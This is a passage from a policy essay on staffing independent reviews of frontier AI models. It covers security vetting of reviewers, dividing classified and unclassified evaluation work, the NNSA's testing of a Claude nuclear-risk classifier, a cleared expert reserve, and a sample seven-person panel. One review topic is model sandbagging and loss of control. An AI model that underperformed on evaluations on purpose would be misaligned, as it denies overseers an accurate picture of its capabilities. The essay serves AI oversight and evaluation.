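### Matching the vetting to the job

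A control plan also has to set out how thoroughly to check each person. The Just Security article proposes basing this on how much harm someone in that job could do.

| Access | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work at an AI company | Immigration status, and a search of government lists of restricted people |
| Questioning unreleased models, or running weapons or hacking tests | A closer look at travel, contacts and business ties abroad |
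| Moving model weights or disabling safeguards | A detailed questionnaire and continuous monitoring, using factors like those in the clearance guidelines |

Most outside reviewers would belong in the middle row. The check for that row is modelled on an ITAR provision about "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business. Nationality alone doesn't rule a person out under that provision.

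*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) sets out defences that could plausibly stop the world's most capable state hackers. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. Under the standard, anyone with unescorted access to the area that holds the model weights must be vetted in proportion to that access.

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the standard, is developing two ways to vet staff. In one, the government investigates staff and decides who is suitable, which gives the strongest assurance but might need new legal powers. In the other, companies run their own system with five sensitivity levels, and recheck anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose monitoring turns up a problem. The task force doesn't know whether the private version is good enough, and its *Open Questions* asks for evidence.

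There are good reasons to doubt that a company can vet these experts adequately. It can't search intelligence files. In California, where most of the frontier developers are based, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone must describe the inquiry to that person, get written permission and offer a copy of the report on request. Tom Lyons, of the counter-espionage group 2430 Group, told a Senate committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't be shared with the candidate.

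The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a week before the letter to Anthropic, offers some help. It gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence director and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with AI companies, which may include "assisting with personnel vetting." The deadline fell in early October. The partnerships are voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* notes, and the memorandum does not describe the vetting help.

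The Just Security article suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would avoid the problem Lyons described, but an employee who was denied access might never learn why. A foreign researcher should have the same chance to respond that a contractor's employee has when the government refuses her a clearance.

Even a good check will flag many harmless people, because spies are rare. Suppose one of a company's 500 technical staff is spying for a foreign state. A review of foreign contacts that catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would flag about 50 innocent employees and probably the spy. If the company reviews only the 50 people with the most sensitive access, the false alarms fall to about five, but it will miss the spy if he is among the other 450. Most flagged employees would be innocent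 either way, so a flag should lead to closer supervision or different work rather than dismissal.

Logging prompts and answers would help catch someone who used a model to extract weapons information, but it would not detect a recorder like the one prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan planted behind a conference-room television at OpenAI.

The events of June show why companies should at least know which of their staff are foreign persons. With an up-to-date list, Anthropic could in principle have kept the models running for staff who were citizens or permanent residents while it negotiated, even if it had to cut off its customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal checks on users' nationality. Evaluation groups should consider this too, and they should take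 legal advice because anti-discrimination law limits how employers may use the information.

### Dividing the work

Control plans and private vetting don't give anyone access to classified evidence. If a review needs that evidence, the organiser can divide the work. People without clearances design the tests and judge the methods, and people with clearances run the classified part and report a conclusion that everyone can read.

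The best precedent is the testing of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for nuclear risks. In April 2024, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

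NNSA staff tested Claude models in a secure environment for a year, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company's team. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a smaller AI system that flags suspicious conversations. The partners tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts, and the NNSA confirmed whether the classifier had judged them correctly, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier was 96% accurate in testing.

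The NNSA's staff therefore saw what Claude had said about nuclear weapons. Anthropic's team saw the list of warning signs and learned whether the classifier had judged the invented prompts correctly. Any Anthropic employees with the right clearances may have seen more. The public got the accuracy figure. Sharing the list with one company's team doesn't make it public, so an outside reviewer couldn't assume she would be allowed to read it.

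This division suited Anthropic because it wanted a filter, which its engineers could build from a list of warning signs without knowing how close Claude had come to describing a working bomb. A review panel needs to know that or rely on someone who does.

Reviewers without a clearance could still have asked which mistakes the classifier made and how realistic its test prompts were. On 300 prompts, 96% accuracy means about a dozen mistakes. The classifier is much less useful if it missed a dozen questions about bombs than if it raised a dozen false alarms about power stations, and the overall figure doesn't show which happened. Invented prompts may also be easier to catch than prompts from someone trying hard to avoid detection.

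For a review, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The uncleared members write the protocol. It fixes how many attempts the model gets at each task, which tools it may use, how to score the answers and what result would change the verdict.
2. They rehearse the test on unclassified tasks of a similar kind and correct the faults they find.
3. The cleared members replace these with the classified tasks, run the test and record every departure from the protocol.
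4. The cleared members fill in a form whose headings the panel and the agency agreed beforehand. It gives the number of tasks, how many turned out to be faulty, how many attempts the model had, whether it crossed the threshold and how confident they are.
5. Officials check the form for classified information and release it. The uncleared members can send back questions, and officials check those answers too.

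The form matters because the agency that runs a classified benchmark also helps decide what the panel may publish about it. Officials might leave out an embarrassing fault without meaning to hide anything. If the form has a space for faulty tasks and the agency leaves it blank, the other members can at least see that something is missing.

NSPM-11 could make the method easier to check. It directs the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, to draw up standard methods for testing AI in national security, and to submit them for review before publication "where appropriate". If the agencies publish the methods, uncleared experts can look for weaknesses in them even while the tasks and scores stay secret.

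Questions about nuclear weapons need extra care, because an uncleared expert who writes realistic ones might create Restricted Data that she isn't allowed to possess. She should specify how many attempts the model gets and which tools it can use, and leave writing the questions to people with access to Restricted Data.

This division requires two sets of people, and official checks could use up much of a 30-day review, so the members should write and rehearse the protocol before the model arrives. The arrangement also fails when a fault exists only in the classified tasks. For example, the scoring program might work in rehearsal but reject a correct answer to a classified task. Unless a cleared member knows how such tests go wrong, the panel will report a score that is too low without realizing it.

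### Clearing a group in advance

To get that cleared member, the government has to start her paperwork long before it needs her. The Institute for Law & AI's proposal for a national reserve would do this, and NSPM-11 contains a similar idea. It gives the government's personnel office 120 days to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. The memorandum doesn't specify how big the reserve will be, whether members must be citizens or whether they will be cleared. If they have no clearances when a model arrives, the reserve will do little for a review that requires them.

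A useful reserve needn't be large. If 80% of its members have no conflict of interest with a given developer and half can come at short notice, each member has a 40% chance of being available. With 12 members, the chance of finding at least five reviewers is only 56%. With 20 members, it is about 95%. The reserve would need roughly 36 members to have the same chance of staffing two reviews at once, with five people on each.

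If 80% of candidates pass the investigation, the agency would have to nominate 25 people to get 20. At current clearance times, someone nominated in January could start around September. The agency also has to replace reserve members whose skills have gone out of date. If hands-on experience stays useful for three years, a group of 20 needs about seven new members a year, which requires about nine nominations. Fewer members would need replacing if they worked regularly with current models.

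Finding the right 20 people is the hard part. By the earlier estimate, only about 22 experienced evaluators are clearable, independent and available, so a reserve made up entirely of them would need nearly all of them. A more realistic reserve would have perhaps six experienced evaluators, and the rest would be specialists in hacking, biology or statistics. The chance that at least one of the six can serve would then matter more than the size of the whole group. If each of the six has a 40% chance of being able to serve, there is a 95% chance of getting at least one and a 77% chance of getting at least two.

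A standing group can also lose its independence. Members who rely on an agency for their appointments may hesitate to criticise its benchmark, and developers will try to hire the best of them. Fixed terms would reduce the pressure from the agency. The organiser can respond to recruitment by developers only by asking for a new declaration of interests before each review and keeping enough members to replace those who leave.

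### An exception for one person

A reserve of citizens will not help if only Luca understands a method. The remaining option is an LAA, a single-project permission that the government grants only when no suitable citizen is readily available. An LAA is worth seeking for a planned series of Secret-level tests if the government would be willing to share the results with Italy. Luca's sponsor would probably have to start most of a year ahead, so an LAA is almost no use for a surprise review.

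Before applying, the organiser should ask whether Luca could teach his method to someone with a clearance. He could spend a week with Grace on an unclassified model, watch her use the method and correct her mistakes. His employer would have to agree, since the method may be a trade secret, but no security official would have to approve the training if the material were neither classified nor export-controlled. A week may not be long enough, and Grace might follow the steps correctly but still miss something Luca would have noticed at once. A rehearsal with planted faults would show whether she was ready. If she kept failing, the results would help his sponsor argue that no citizen could do the job.

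### Staffing a five-topic review

For example, a panel might have 30 days to review a new model from the company where Luca works. It has to judge five topics, two of which, hacking and nuclear weapons, involve classified evidence. Luca can't join the panel because he works for the developer, but he can explain the company's records.

The organiser's panel has seven members. Farah trained as a biologist and now tests models at a non-profit group. Mei, a US citizen who studies sandbagging, and Tomás, who secures computer systems, have no clearance. Grace, who is good at drawing out what a model can do, joined a standing group last year and now has a Top Secret clearance. Daniel, who knows how foreign governments attack American networks, has one too. The other two are a Chinese statistician on a temporary visa and a weapons physicist from a national laboratory who has a Q authorisation for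 nuclear data.

| Topic | Evidence | Who judges it | Who helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Unclassified, with some export-controlled answers | Farah | The statistician checks the scoring method but doesn't run the tests or read the answers |
| Sandbagging and loss of control | Company secrets | Mei and the statistician | Luca explains the training records |
| Protection of the model weights | Company secrets | Tomás | Daniel advises, using only unclassified information |
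| Hacking | Company tests and the NSA's classified benchmark | Grace and Daniel | Tomás writes questions about the method for them to put to the NSA |
| Nuclear weapons | Restricted Data | The physicist | Farah reviews the unclassified protocol |

Only three of the seven need access to classified information. If the organiser had required everyone to have it, she would have lost Farah and the statistician for good, and Mei and Tomás for this review.

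Grace and Daniel can judge the hacking results together. Daniel can recognise which tasks would matter to a foreign attacker, and Grace can tell whether the test gave the model a fair chance at them. They can read the same pages and discuss them freely once the NSA has confirmed their need to know and admitted them to any compartment involved. The organiser should set the NSA a deadline for this, perhaps the twentieth day, because two people could hardly examine the evidence properly in less than ten days.

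The nuclear topic is less well staffed, even though it also has an expert on weapons and an expert on testing. The physicist can say whether an answer would help someone build a bomb. She has never worked on a frontier model, so she can't say whether a more skilful tester would have got a more dangerous answer. Farah could probably judge that if she saw the questions and answers, but she isn't allowed to see them. Grace has the skill and a Top Secret clearance, but the Energy Department decides separately who may see Restricted Data.

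If the unclassified protocol shows that the testers gave the model one attempt at each question and no tools, Farah can point out that this is too little to establish what the model can do. Neither she nor the physicist can tell how much difference ten attempts would have made.

At this point the panel should report that it lacked the expertise to judge. A panel is qualified on a topic if at least one independent member, or several who can discuss the same evidence, can both read the decisive material and say whether the test would have detected the danger. Grace and Daniel meet that standard for hacking. The physicist and Farah don't meet it for nuclear weapons, because they need to combine their knowledge and classification rules prevent them from doing so. Adding three more physicists wouldn't change this, although on other topics a larger panel can make up for somewhat weaker members.

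The report might read: "The answers we examined contained no usable information about weapons design. No member with access to them could judge whether better testing would have produced any." Each member should sign only for the topics whose evidence she has seen. The overall verdict should cover the four topics that the panel could judge and leave the nuclear one open, because good results on the other topics are no evidence about the nuclear danger.

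The developer may object that it is bearing the consequences of the government's failure to find staff. The objection is fair if the panel announces the gap on the thirtieth day. The organiser could have spotted the gap when she drew up the table, before the model arrived, and asked the Energy Department either to authorise Grace or to lend someone with both nuclear access and experience of testing models. If the department can do neither in time, the officials who receive the report will know that one topic needs one more test and what kind of person has to run it.
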